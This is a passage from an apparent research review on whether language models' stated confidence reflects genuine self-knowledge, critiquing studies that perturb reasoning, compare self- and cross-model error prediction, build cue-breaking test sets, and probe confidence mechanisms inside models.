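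| Qwen 2.5 | 0.329 / 0.274 | 0.205 / 0.501 | 0.245 / 0.297 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 / 0.660 | 0.128 / 0.654 | 0.132 / 0.245 |

Suppression lowered ECE in seven of the nine models, and the paper concludes that the phrases affect confidence causally. But injection, which should have had the opposite effect, also lowered ECE in five. Only R1 Llama and Phi-4 changed as predicted under both instructions, and each instruction made both models less accurate.

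R1 Llama has the largest fall in ECE, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 25%, which is close to guessing on all five datasets. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's average confidence can't have been above 33%, roughly matching its low accuracy. AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.528, and the Brier score worsened from 0.615 to 0.769. The published Brier scores appear to be summed over all the options. On that scale, an even guess among four options scores 0.75 (author's arithmetic).

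Qwen 2.5 improved for a different reason. Its accuracy rose from 27% to 50%, so if it remained overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose by about 10 points (author's arithmetic), whereas suppressing overconfident language should lower confidence. Although the version tested has 72 billion parameters, its accuracy started near chance on four of the five datasets, so the prompt or reply format may have caused the low scores. R1 Qwen3's results also need checking, because its accuracy on MathQA was exactly 100% under suppression.

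Phi-4 mini looks like the best case because its ECE fell sharply, its AUROC rose from 0.509 to 0.711 and its overall accuracy barely changed. But that overall accuracy combines a fall from 70.5% to 53.6% on MMLU with a rise from 63.4% to 78.0% on HellaSwag, a commonsense set that supplies almost half the questions. Its Brier score also got worse.

The instructions did more than change which phrases the model used. In the suppression prompt, the researchers also told the model that these phrases led to overconfidence. Without that statement, Nemotron's ECE was 0.404, barely below its normal 0.415. In the injection prompt, they told the model it was underconfident and asked for decisive language. A cleaner test would change one phrase in finished reasoning and keep everything else the same.

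*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) made a simpler edit of this kind, adding words such as "possibly" and "certainly" to factual statements. In two instruction-tuned Gemma models, "certainly" reduced overconfidence. So assured wording doesn't reliably raise a model's confidence, just as it doesn't reliably signal a correct answer.

### Corrupting the reasoning

Editing a model's argument is more informative than editing its tone. *ReFIne* (2025) describes a test that put errors or incoherent passages into a model's reasoning, kept its final answer, and asked for a new confidence. Confidence fell for every model size and dataset, for both right and wrong answers, so it depended on the reasoning as well as the answer. However, a model that only reacts to garbled text would also pass this test. A control could add equally odd text that leaves the argument valid, which should not change the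 model's confidence.

Errors that don't look odd are harder to handle. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested five models on multi-step problems after inserting errors into the context without warning. A simple classifier detected the errors from the models' internal states almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. But the models stated only two levels of confidence and were wrong about equally often at both. When the models reasoned step by step, the classifier did just as well, but accuracy on the corrupted problems fell to 1.2%. Writing out the reasoning apparently carried the error through to the answer.

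Researchers can also damage one step at a time to find out which steps matter. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) changes the numbers in one sentence by at most 3 and measures how confidence changes. This controls well for tone because a sentence with 14 in place of 13 sounds just as assured. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step, deletes everything after it, and uses the model's output layer to measure the loss of confidence. The deletion is important because the model can copy the original conclusion if the reasoning still ends with it, as in the experiment with swapped reasoning.

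Tests that shorten the reasoning need a separate control for length. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the length of the reasoning is a practical measure of confidence. A model that had learned this cue might become more confident after a step is deleted, just because the text is shorter. Researchers could compare deleting a necessary step with deleting the same amount of repetition.

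Reasoning can also be free of errors but stop too early. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) asked models for every solution to problems that have several. The models usually listed a few and claimed there were no others. A model's confidence that its list is complete should depend on how widely it has searched.

Many tests of damaged reasoning don't measure confidence. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) covers arithmetic errors, wrong unit conversions, skipped steps, extra steps and sycophancy, but its robustness score depends only on whether the final answer is right. Asking the model for its confidence would make a test like this much more useful here, because it would show whether a model that follows a bad step to a wrong answer also reports lower confidence in that answer.

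### A worked example

Finlay and colleagues tested CALIBER on mathematics problems, including one about flu. One person catches it, and after two rounds of infection 196 people have had it. The task is to find how many people each infected person infects per round. If that number is $x$, then $1+x$ people have had flu after one round and $(1+x)^2$ after two, so $x$ is 13.

The smaller CALIBER model was 80% confident before reasoning. It then wrote $1+x+x^2=196$, which leaves out the people whom the original patient infects in the second round. This equation has no whole-number solution. The model tried 13 and 14, found that neither worked, and answered 14 with 30% confidence. The answer was wrong, but the model was right to lower its confidence, because a failed check is evidence against the answer. This is a chosen example, so it doesn't show how often the model lowers its confidence after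 a failed check.

The table gives sound responses to several changes for a model that solves the original problem in 80% of its attempts. The model has just reasoned its way to 13 and, after checking the result, is 95% confident in it.

| Change | Sound answer | Sound confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Add "31 of them were children" | 13 | Stays near 95% |
| Replace 196 with 225 | 14 | Stays near 95%, since the calculation is no harder |
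| Replace "two rounds" with "several rounds" | The problem doesn't give enough information | Low for any number, high for the statement that information is missing |
| Replace the equation with $1+x+x^2=196$ and the answer with 14 | 13, after correcting the equation | Falls close to zero for 14, which gives 211 |
| Replace the equation in the same way but keep the answer 13 | 13 | Stays high if the model can check 13 against the question, and otherwise falls |
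| Delete the step that takes the square root | 13 | Hardly changes, since the step is easy to redo |
| Delete all the reasoning but keep the answer 13 | 13 | Returns to about 80%, unless the model checks the answer again |

A model that bases its confidence on how hard a question looks would respond correctly to the extra clause and the new number. It would probably fail when "two" becomes "several", because the question looks almost the same. A model that reacts to anything unusual would lower its confidence after the bad equation, but might also do so after the harmless clause about children. A model that copies its conclusion would stay confident in 14.

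The first two rows also assume that the change doesn't affect accuracy. If an irrelevant clause makes the model less accurate, its confidence should fall too.

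## Questions on which difficulty cues no longer predict success

Suppose a student can predict which of her exam answers are wrong, but a classmate who has seen only the questions can predict them just as well. Her predictions may be useful, but they are no evidence that she has special insight into what she knows. Researchers can run the same check on a language model by having a second model predict its errors. The second model has no access to the first model's internal state, so it must rely on the question, the answer if given, and its own knowledge of the subject.

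### Predicting another model's errors

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this check with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Both models answered MMLU questions in free text, and a judge model with the answer key graded the responses. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to predict whether its own responses were correct and, in a separate run, whether the other model's were. They used about 10,000 graded responses for training and about 3,500 for testing. One version of the predictor received only the question, and the other also received the response.

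| AUROC | Qwen predicts | Llama predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's correctness, question only | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama's correctness, question only | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen's correctness, response shown | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama's correctness, response shown | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better predictor in every row, and when it could read the response, its lead was larger on Llama's answers than on its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which makes it better at judging another model's answers. Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%. Most of Qwen's advantage disappears when it can't read the response.

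Comparing the average of the two self-predictions with the average of the two cross-predictions cancels out a general difference in skill. When the models see only the question, the averages are 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for cross-prediction. When they also see the response, the averages are 0.813 and 0.830 (author's arithmetic). If the models had any special access to their own correctness, it improved their predictions very little here.

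The paper's main comparison is weaker evidence than these figures. In it, without seeing the responses, Llama correctly predicted 77.6% of its own results and Qwen correctly predicted 78.2% of Llama's. But Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would do as well as either model.

Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without fine-tuning. The average AUROC was 0.685 when a model predicted its own correctness and 0.694 when it predicted another's (author's arithmetic). Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five models, but it predicted its own correctness less well than any other model's.

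After training on the graded responses of eight models together, Qwen3-8B predicted whether its own answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 after training on its own responses alone. The joint training used eight times as many responses, which may explain part of the gain. Another version was given only the question, the chosen option and the name of the model that had answered. Removing the name lowered AUROC by only 0.005, so most of what the predictor had learned applied to language models in general.

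A small experiment in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) gave a similar result for stated predictions. Qwen3.5-9B learned to predict its accuracy on a type of question after seeing five of its earlier answers, without being told which were right. Its predictions tracked its particular weaknesses under different image conditions. But another model that learned to predict Qwen's accuracy from the same five answers did about as well, so the information was apparently in the answers.

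### What agreement between models can hide

Equal performance doesn't prove that a model has no private information, because the outsider may reach the same score in a different way. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that this happens because models tend to fail on the same questions. If a second model's internal state indicates whether that model will succeed, it is also a good predictor of whether the first model will.

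The study tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math questions. For each model, probes were trained to predict whether its answer would be correct. One probe read the model's own internal state at the end of the question, before any answer, and the others read its peers' states on the same question. Across all the questions, the peers' states predicted correctness about as well as the model's own, except that Gemma's own state had a small advantage on factual questions.

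The two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the probes again on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

They trained the probes on all the questions rather than retraining them on this subset. Within the subset, the target model fails whenever the peer succeeds, so a retrained probe could predict the target's success perfectly by inverting the peer's private signal.

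On the disagreement subset, a model's own state predicted its correctness better than a peer's did for every model and every factual dataset. The paper puts the advantage at about 5%. This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own state closes:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{peer}}}{1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{peer}}}$$

A rise from 0.500 to 0.525 counts as a 5% gain. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen-3-32B as a peer, the three original models' gains in AUROC ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over the network's layers, and not all were statistically significant. At the best layer, the gains ranged from 0.030 to 0.081.

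The advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which would fit a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact. But when Ashuach and colleagues gave the models only the names and nouns from a factual question, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance. A good part of the signal may therefore be how familiar the model is with the things mentioned.

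There was no such advantage in mathematics. On the MATH problems, probes of the model's own state did slightly worse than probes of the best peer's state. On GSM1K, a set of school-level problems, probes of the peers' states often did much better, though these figures are rough because the subsets had only 142 to 216 questions. The probes also read the state before the model had written any working, so this test would miss any private information about its attempt that the state might gain while the model solves the problem.

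### Whether selecting on disagreement biases the result

Not retraining the probes solves one problem, but a probe trained on all the questions has learned to treat the peer's success as evidence that the target will succeed too. On the disagreement subset, the target always fails when the peer succeeds, so any private signal in the peer pushes the probe toward the wrong prediction.

In an extreme example, two models each get half the questions right, and they are both right or both wrong on 80% of them. The peer's state perfectly predicts whether the peer will be right, while the target's state gives no information about whether the target will be right. Across all the questions, the peer's state predicts the target's correctness with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.50 for the target's own state. On the disagreement subset, the 20% where only one model is right, the peer's AUROC drops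 to 0 and the target's stays at 0.50 (author's arithmetic). The target then seems to have a large private advantage, although it has no private information.

Ashuach and colleagues respond to a different objection, that the models may disagree mainly on harder questions, by arguing that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe about equally. Scores were much lower on the disagreement subset, but probes of a model's own state still consistently outperformed probes of its peers' states. An inverted peer signal would produce the same pattern, so this result doesn't rule out that explanation.

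The factual result is still informative. If neither model in a pair had a private signal, the selection would have nothing to invert, and neither model should gain much from it. In the example, swapping the two models' roles also gives an advantage of 0.50, because the other model has private information. So an advantage in both directions suggests that at least one model has private information, but it doesn't identify which, and the selection can exaggerate the size of the advantage. For mathematics, no private advantage appeared, even though the selection bias should have helped one to appear.

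A third model could provide a fairer comparison. If all three models are similarly accurate and similarly related, the third model's success should match the target's about as often as the peer's on questions where the target and peer disagree. Its private signal would then neither help nor mislead.

Another test compares different answers to the same question. *Pinocchio* (2026) does this for an estimator that reads the responses of several models. On questions that some models got right and others wrong, the researchers swapped in the other models' answers. The estimator's score distinguished correct swapped-in answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.705 over 14,687 combinations.

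The same paper measures how much of a pooled AUROC comes from difficulty by shuffling the verdicts among the responses to each question, keeping the number of correct ones the same, and computing the AUROC again. Any above-chance performance that remains must come from differences between questions. This method doesn't require a list of cues. However, the paper's estimator didn't write the answers it scores, so its success means that even confidence that responds to the particular answer may only show that the model is good at grading answers.

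### Popular wrong answers

Disagreement subsets depend on which models are compared. Researchers can instead look for questions on which a known cue misleads. Fame is a good candidate because models often give a wrong answer that is better known than the right one.

How strongly a model favours well-known answers depends on the subject. Ni and colleagues measured an entity's popularity by counting links from Wikipedia pages in different languages. When ChatGPT got a basketball player's birthplace wrong, the city it named had a median popularity of 186, compared with 75 for the right city. Only 13% of these wrong answers were distinct, so it kept naming the same well-known places. When it got a film's director wrong, however, the person it named had a median popularity of 5, compared with 21 for the right director. A test set of obscure directors would therefore not necessarily lead the model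 to name better-known ones.

Another cue is co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. A model may name a film's producer as its director because the film and the producer are often mentioned together. For ChatGPT's wrong answers about songs, the correlation between co-occurrence and token probability was 0.66 after the researchers controlled for the other popularity measures. The correlation was only 0.18 for its right answers, which had high confidence nearly everywhere and so left less variation to explain.

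Co-occurrence still helps predict which answers are right, so a model can improve its predictions by learning it. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict correctness from token probability and co-occurrence, and compared it with the same network given token probability alone. Calibration error fell from 0.36 to about 0.05 in both cases, so rescaling token probability accounts for nearly all of that improvement. AUROC rose from 0.839 to 0.877 with co-occurrence, but only to 0.840 without it.

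In a second comparison, which kept the original mix of right and wrong answers, co-occurrence added 0.041 to AUROC on familiar datasets and 0.017 on new ones (author's arithmetic). The cue therefore partly carries over to new datasets, which makes it harder to expose with an ordinary distribution-shift test. A better test would include films whose best-known associate is the director and equally famous films whose best-known associate is someone else. On such a test, confidence that depends only on how strongly a name is associated with a film couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

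Keeping only the questions on which the model gives a famous but wrong answer would be a mistake, because it would leave no right answers for comparison. A model that had simply lowered its confidence on every question would then appear to have improved.

### Missing definitions

Familiar words can mislead in the same way as famous names. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in an exhibit. A later clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model given only that clause may wrongly conclude that the distributor must also report unauthorised use of a similar name that isn't on the list.

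A controlled test used a made-up vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with new meanings, some were invented words, and some were ordinary words with their usual meanings. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the multiple-choice questions about redefined words wrong, compared with 25% for invented words and 15% for ordinary ones. GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors, but the order was the same. Invented words look harder than redefined ones, so a model that lowered its confidence for unfamiliar words would be most cautious about the invented words, even though redefined words led to more errors.

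DeepSeek's stated confidence only weakly predicted its errors on 456 of these questions, with an AUROC of 0.617. Agreement among ten sampled answers did no better, at 0.616. On the redefined words alone, the AUROC was 0.463 for stated confidence and 0.557 for agreement. In a larger set of 761 questions, the model's first answer was wrong on 229, and on 93 of those all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer.

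This is good evidence that confidence doesn't protect a user from such errors, but weaker evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge. The clause about trademarks contains no hint of a special meaning, so even someone with perfect insight into her own memory couldn't find the mistake by checking her answer against what she remembers. At best, she could remember that contracts often redefine ordinary words and be less sure of all her answers about contracts, which would mean relying on another shallow cue.

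Supplying the definition seems to make a model's confidence much better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Wu and Xiao tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a confidence with each answer. On the synthetic questions, a short explanation of the term, drafted from the source, raised the AUROC of Jev's confidence from 0.643 to 0.815. On questions about real contracts, definition text raised it from 0.636 to 0.868.

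As Wu and Xiao point out, the explanation also changes which questions Jev gets wrong. Suppose a model makes 25 errors. Twenty have the same spread of confidence as its right answers, and five have lower confidence than any right answer, so the AUROC is 0.60. If the explanation corrects those 20 errors, the AUROC rises to 1.0 even though no confidence value has changed (author's arithmetic).

To remove this confound, researchers could keep the answer the model gave without the definition, add the definition, and ask the model again how confident it is in that answer. Its confidence should fall when the definition shows that the answer is wrong and stay high otherwise.

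Faulty answer keys are also a problem, because a confident correct answer can be scored as an overconfident error. Models drafted the keys here, and when two other models checked 20 questions from each source, both supported the key for 18 synthetic questions, 13 contract questions and only 3 questions from Reddit glossaries. Wu and Xiao rightly treat the Reddit results as exploratory. They also found that removing 14 questions with bad or unsupported keys barely changed how well a separate difficulty score ranked errors, although they hadn't reviewed most of the keys.

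### Unanswerable questions and invented entities

Many unanswerable questions are easy to recognise, so sorting them from answerable ones tests reading comprehension. This makes them a less ideal test of calibration than they seem, even though high confidence in any definite answer to them must be wrong. SelfAware, a widely used benchmark, includes "Do you like to go to the mountains?" among its unanswerable questions. Seo and colleagues object that the question has the same label for every model, however much the model knows about mountains.

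Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, measured how well style alone separates answerable from unanswerable questions in SelfAware. A classifier that only counted the words in each question achieved an AUROC of 0.87, and probes of five models' internal states reached 0.97 to 0.99. On CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, the same probes reached only 0.65 to 0.70. A model trained on SelfAware could evidently learn a good deal that is specific to that benchmark.

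About a quarter of the questions in CREPE rest on a false assumption, and the sound ones come from the same forum and the same period. Counting words gets an AUROC of just 0.59 there. The models' own assessments did little better:

| AUROC for detecting unsuitable questions | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Predictor fitted to the answer's token probabilities | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
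| Asking whether the model can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Probe of the internal state | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Wagner also asked the models directly whether the assumption in a CREPE question was sound. Four of the five scored 0.64 to 0.67, and the fifth scored 0.43 because it accepted the assumption in nearly every question. Prompting a model to check assumptions before answering didn't solve the problem, since it then challenged sound assumptions as well as false ones. Such indiscriminate doubt would have scored as success on a test with only unanswerable questions.

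The low token-probability figures on SelfAware are less bad than they look, because even ideal confidence would separate answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.71 (author's arithmetic). The five models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, and ideal confidence would be high for those answers and low for all others, whether or not the question was answerable. A better test of confidence in an answer would compare right answers with definite answers to unanswerable questions. A reply that such a question has no answer needs to be scored separately, because high confidence in it would be justified.

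Invented entities allow closer control of the wording. Wagner put the names of real and non-existent countries into the same question templates, and the token probabilities of Gemma 2 2B separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. But the real countries were prominent, so a model would also pass this test if its confidence fell for every rare name, including that of a small town it could answer questions about correctly. Including obscure real places would help to distinguish low confidence caused by a rare name from low confidence caused by missing knowledge. The invented names would also need to look as natural as the real ones.

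When an ordinary question is missing a necessary fact, its style gives even less sign that it can't be answered. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem that is unanswerable because it never defines one of its variables. The paper also cites earlier findings that models trained by reinforcement learning may invent a missing condition and answer with high confidence. In reading comprehension, SQuAD 2.0 already uses a similar idea. According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), it pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones designed to fool a model.

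Models could still learn the habits of whoever wrote the questions. If every unanswerable problem lacks a definition, a model can identify them all by checking for undefined symbols. That check is sensible, but it won't catch a false assumption or an invented country. Researchers who train on one kind of unanswerable question should therefore test on another, as Wagner did with the probes.

### What a good cue-breaking set needs

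This part of the test relies mainly on matched pairs of questions. Each pair should share its topic, length, format and apparent difficulty, but differ in something that affects whether the model's answer is right. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) used tasks from a graduate economics exam with and without a red herring. It also asked the models to rate the difficulty of every task without solving it. They could pick out the very hardest tasks, but below those their ratings barely followed their success rate. The paper finds that the red herring lowered success rates most where the models were most confident, as measured by these ratings. Since the success rate can't fall on tasks a model never solves, the paper repeated the analysis without the tasks the model had rarely solved.

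Researchers should choose the pairs before they see the tested model's answers. Picking questions because a model was confident and wrong guarantees a bad result for that model, and picking them because two models disagreed brings back the inverted signal described above.

The next check is whether a cue-only baseline, like the ones used earlier for trained confidence, does no better than chance on the new set. Researchers need to test two predictors, one fitted to the old questions and one fitted to part of the new set and tested on the rest, with both members of each pair on the same side of the split. If the second predictor beats chance, the new set has its own stylistic cues that training could exploit. An AUROC well below 0.5 is also a problem, because the cues still predict success in the opposite direction, and a model could learn the reversal.

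Word counts are a weak baseline, so a language model fine-tuned on the question text should also do no better than chance at predicting success. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how such a check can change the conclusion. Before a model had stated any answer, a probe of its internal state predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. On a second set of questions, built to test for difficulty, a baseline that used features of the question did about as well as the internal states. Some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question.

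A question's format and grading can also help predict whether an answer will be marked correct. Seo and colleagues note that a guess has at least an even chance of being right on a question with two options, but almost no chance on an open-ended one. Some datasets list only one of several right answers, for instance giving physics as Daniel Bernoulli's only field. If such omissions are common in one topic, a model can learn to be less confident on that topic without learning anything about its own mistakes.

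Finally, the set must have enough right and wrong answers of each kind. It needs easy-looking questions that the model gets wrong and hard-looking ones that it gets right, as well as the usual combinations. When confidence carries no information and has no ties, the standard error of AUROC with $n_+$ right and $n_-$ wrong answers is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n_++n_-+1}{12\,n_+n_-}}$$

DeepSeek made 21 errors on Wu and Xiao's roughly 142 questions about ordinary words, so chance alone could move an AUROC there by 0.13 in either direction at the usual 95% level. For GPT-6 Astra, which made 6 errors, the margin is 0.24. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers, it would be 0.06 (author's arithmetic). These margins are for independent questions and would be wider for related ones, such as several about the same term.

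A capable model may make too few errors on some kinds of question, so researchers will often need to write more questions of those kinds than they expect to use. They can randomly drop surplus questions that the model answered correctly, which on average leaves the AUROC within each kind of question unchanged. But dropping these questions lowers the model's apparent accuracy, so researchers should compute ECE and the Brier score on the full set first.

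## Where stated confidence comes from inside the model

Most of the tests so far change what a model reads and record what it writes. They can show, for example, that confidence depends on the answer, but not which signal inside the model is responsible. Researchers can look for that signal directly by studying the model's internal activity.

### Probing, patching and steering

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. It uses the activations at the end of the text to choose the next token. With an open model, researchers can read and change these numbers.

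Probes like those described earlier predict something from the model's activations without changing them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The result also depends on what the probe learned to predict. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes some probes that predict whether an answer is right and others that predict how often the model gets the question right in 50 attempts. The second kind could succeed just by recognising how hard the question is.

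Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model states high confidence in its answer to one question and low confidence in its answer to another. If copying the activations at one position from the second run into the first lowers the stated confidence, that position holds something that stated confidence depends on. In steering, researchers add a fixed pattern to the activations, usually the average difference between runs with high and low confidence, and check whether the output shifts as expected.

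Patching and steering can therefore show what causes a model's stated confidence, which a probe can't. But a pattern made from high- and low-confidence runs captures any difference between them, which could be how likely the answer is to be right or just how familiar the topic is. To find out which, researchers still need to check the model's answers against an answer key.

### When the model works out its confidence

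In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested two hypotheses. The first is that the model assesses its answer only when asked for a confidence rating. The second, called cached retrieval, is that the model assesses its answer automatically, stores the result and looks it up when asked for a rating.

The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then instructions for rating confidence. It ended with a colon, after which the model wrote a rating such as "Almost certain". A token's activations can depend only on the text up to that point. The line break comes before the instructions, so a confidence signal there can't be a response to them.

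The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on TriviaQA without written reasoning. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, intervened in several ways:

- Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of about 60. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break it had no effect.
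- They replaced the activations of the answer with averages from other questions, which pushed the rating down to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the lost confidence.
- They copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and the rating fell. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused less change.
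- They stopped the final colon from reading certain earlier tokens. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking a control token did. Blocking the line break changed about 21%.

This is good evidence that a confidence signal forms before the model reads the request and then affects the rating. The evidence that this is the main route is weaker. The 21% comes from a short prompt that asked for a single digit, and even there about four in five ratings stayed the same. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the signal could also travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism, not the only one.

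They also tested whether stated confidence is just a report of token probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while a probe at the line break explained 38% (about 75% in another analysis in the paper). Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, didn't affect confidence.

Stated confidence therefore contains information beyond token probability. The researchers suggest that this extra information is a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The model computes its rating from its activations, so thousands of activation values should predict the rating better than six summary figures. The extra information could include the topic or how well known a name in the answer is. It also didn't make stated confidence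 more accurate than token probability, which had an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

### Confidence in whatever the model has answered

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ran the more demanding answer swap described earlier on two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced a wrong answer with the true one, presented it as if the model had given it, and left everything else unchanged. The model's confidence should rise after this swap.

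They measured the model's leaning towards high ratings just before it wrote one:

$$S=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{c\in H}\ell_c-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{c\in L}\ell_c$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the network's score for the first token of the number $c$, $H$ contains six high ratings from 70 to 99, and $L$ contains six low ones from 0 to 30. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, changes in $S$ correlated with changes in the rating at 0.82 and 0.73.

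The true answer lowered confidence in some cases, raised it in others and made little difference in the rest. Zhao and colleagues selected the cases where confidence fell sharply and used a fast approximation of patching to estimate how much each connection in the network contributed. In Qwen, removing 3,000 of about 528,000 connections eliminated 75% to 79% of the leaning towards high ratings. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and eight of the top ten on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other datasets.

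The true answer differs from the model's answer in wording and length as well as correctness, so the researchers repeated the test on Qwen with other substitutes. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect".

| Substitute for the model's answer | Example | Average change in $S$ | Top-ten components shared with the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
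| Another wording of the true answer | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Confidence fell by almost the same amount each time. In these cases, confidence apparently depended on whether the answer was the model's own, and hardly at all on whether the answer was right.

But the researchers chose these cases because the true answer lowered confidence, which excluded every question on which the model recognised the true answer and became more confident. The controls therefore can't show how often confidence is unaffected by the truth. They also cover only one model and one dataset. When Zhao and colleagues analysed the cases where the true answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit, which shared none of its top ten components with the first. The paper reports no substitution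 controls for this second circuit, so it may respond to truth or to something else, such as how well known the true answer is.

Zhao and colleagues then steered the top ten components towards lower confidence. On PopQA, Llama's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020, but they applied the same shift to every question. In all four comparisons in the paper, fitting a simple curve to the stated ratings gave a lower ECE than steering did, and such a curve doesn't improve the ranking of answers.

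Stronger steering probably made Llama's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers increased the strength from 0.5 to 0.6, ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161. They intervened only while the model rated its confidence, so its answers and accuracy stayed the same. With better calibration and unchanged accuracy, the Brier score can hardly have risen unless this separation got worse.

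### How far the two findings fit together

The findings are mostly compatible because Kumaran and colleagues show when a confidence signal forms, while Zhao and colleagues show what confidence responds to in a selected group of errors. A model could assess its answer at the line break, store the result and later turn it into a rating, even if the assessment mainly measured how firmly it held the answer. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 is consistent with this, since models are more often right about answers they hold firmly. Such a signal would resemble output consistency, which confidence followed on unfamiliar topics after training.

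The two papers' interpretations are harder to reconcile. Kumaran and colleagues call stated confidence a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Zhao and colleagues describe a core that is insensitive to correctness. As further evidence of a mismatch, Zhao and colleagues found that their circuit and the one that retrieves the fact share only about three of their top ten components (author's arithmetic from the published overlap). But a separate circuit could receive an accurate assessment from the components that retrieve the fact.

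Neither study settles the question. Kumaran and colleagues compared high-confidence runs with low-confidence runs, not right answers with wrong answers of equal confidence. Their main model was also nine times the size of Zhao and colleagues'. A direct test would replace a random sample of Gemma's wrong answers with correct ones and check whether the signal at the line break rises more than it does when the replacements are plausible but wrong.

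### Confidence and the choice to stand by an answer

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran tested what stated confidence predicts about a model's later behaviour. The model first answers a question and rates its confidence. In a separate step, it sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. The first step doesn't mention this choice.

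The table gives results for four models on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and on science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. The models answered without reasoning and stated their confidence with labels such as "Highly likely".

| | Abstained when right / wrong | Stated confidence: AUROC for correctness | Token probability: AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 62.2% / 75.1% | 0.560 | 0.623 |
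| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 14.1% / 16.9% | 0.533 | 0.660 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 65.1% / 84.6% | 0.587 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-235B, SimpleQA | 6.8% / 13.1% | 0.557 | 0.734 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 78.1% / 85.0% | 0.597 | 0.671 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 2.4% / 10.3% | 0.637 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 60.8% / 78.9% | 0.615 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-235B, MMLU-Pro | 18.1% / 40.5% | 0.645 | 0.714 |

Every model abstained more often when it was wrong, but the rates varied widely and depended on the prompt. When Kumaran removed a warning to be careful from the prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%.

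Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness in all eight cases, with AUROC gaps of 0.05 to 0.26. For token probability, the gaps ranged from −0.06 to 0.14.

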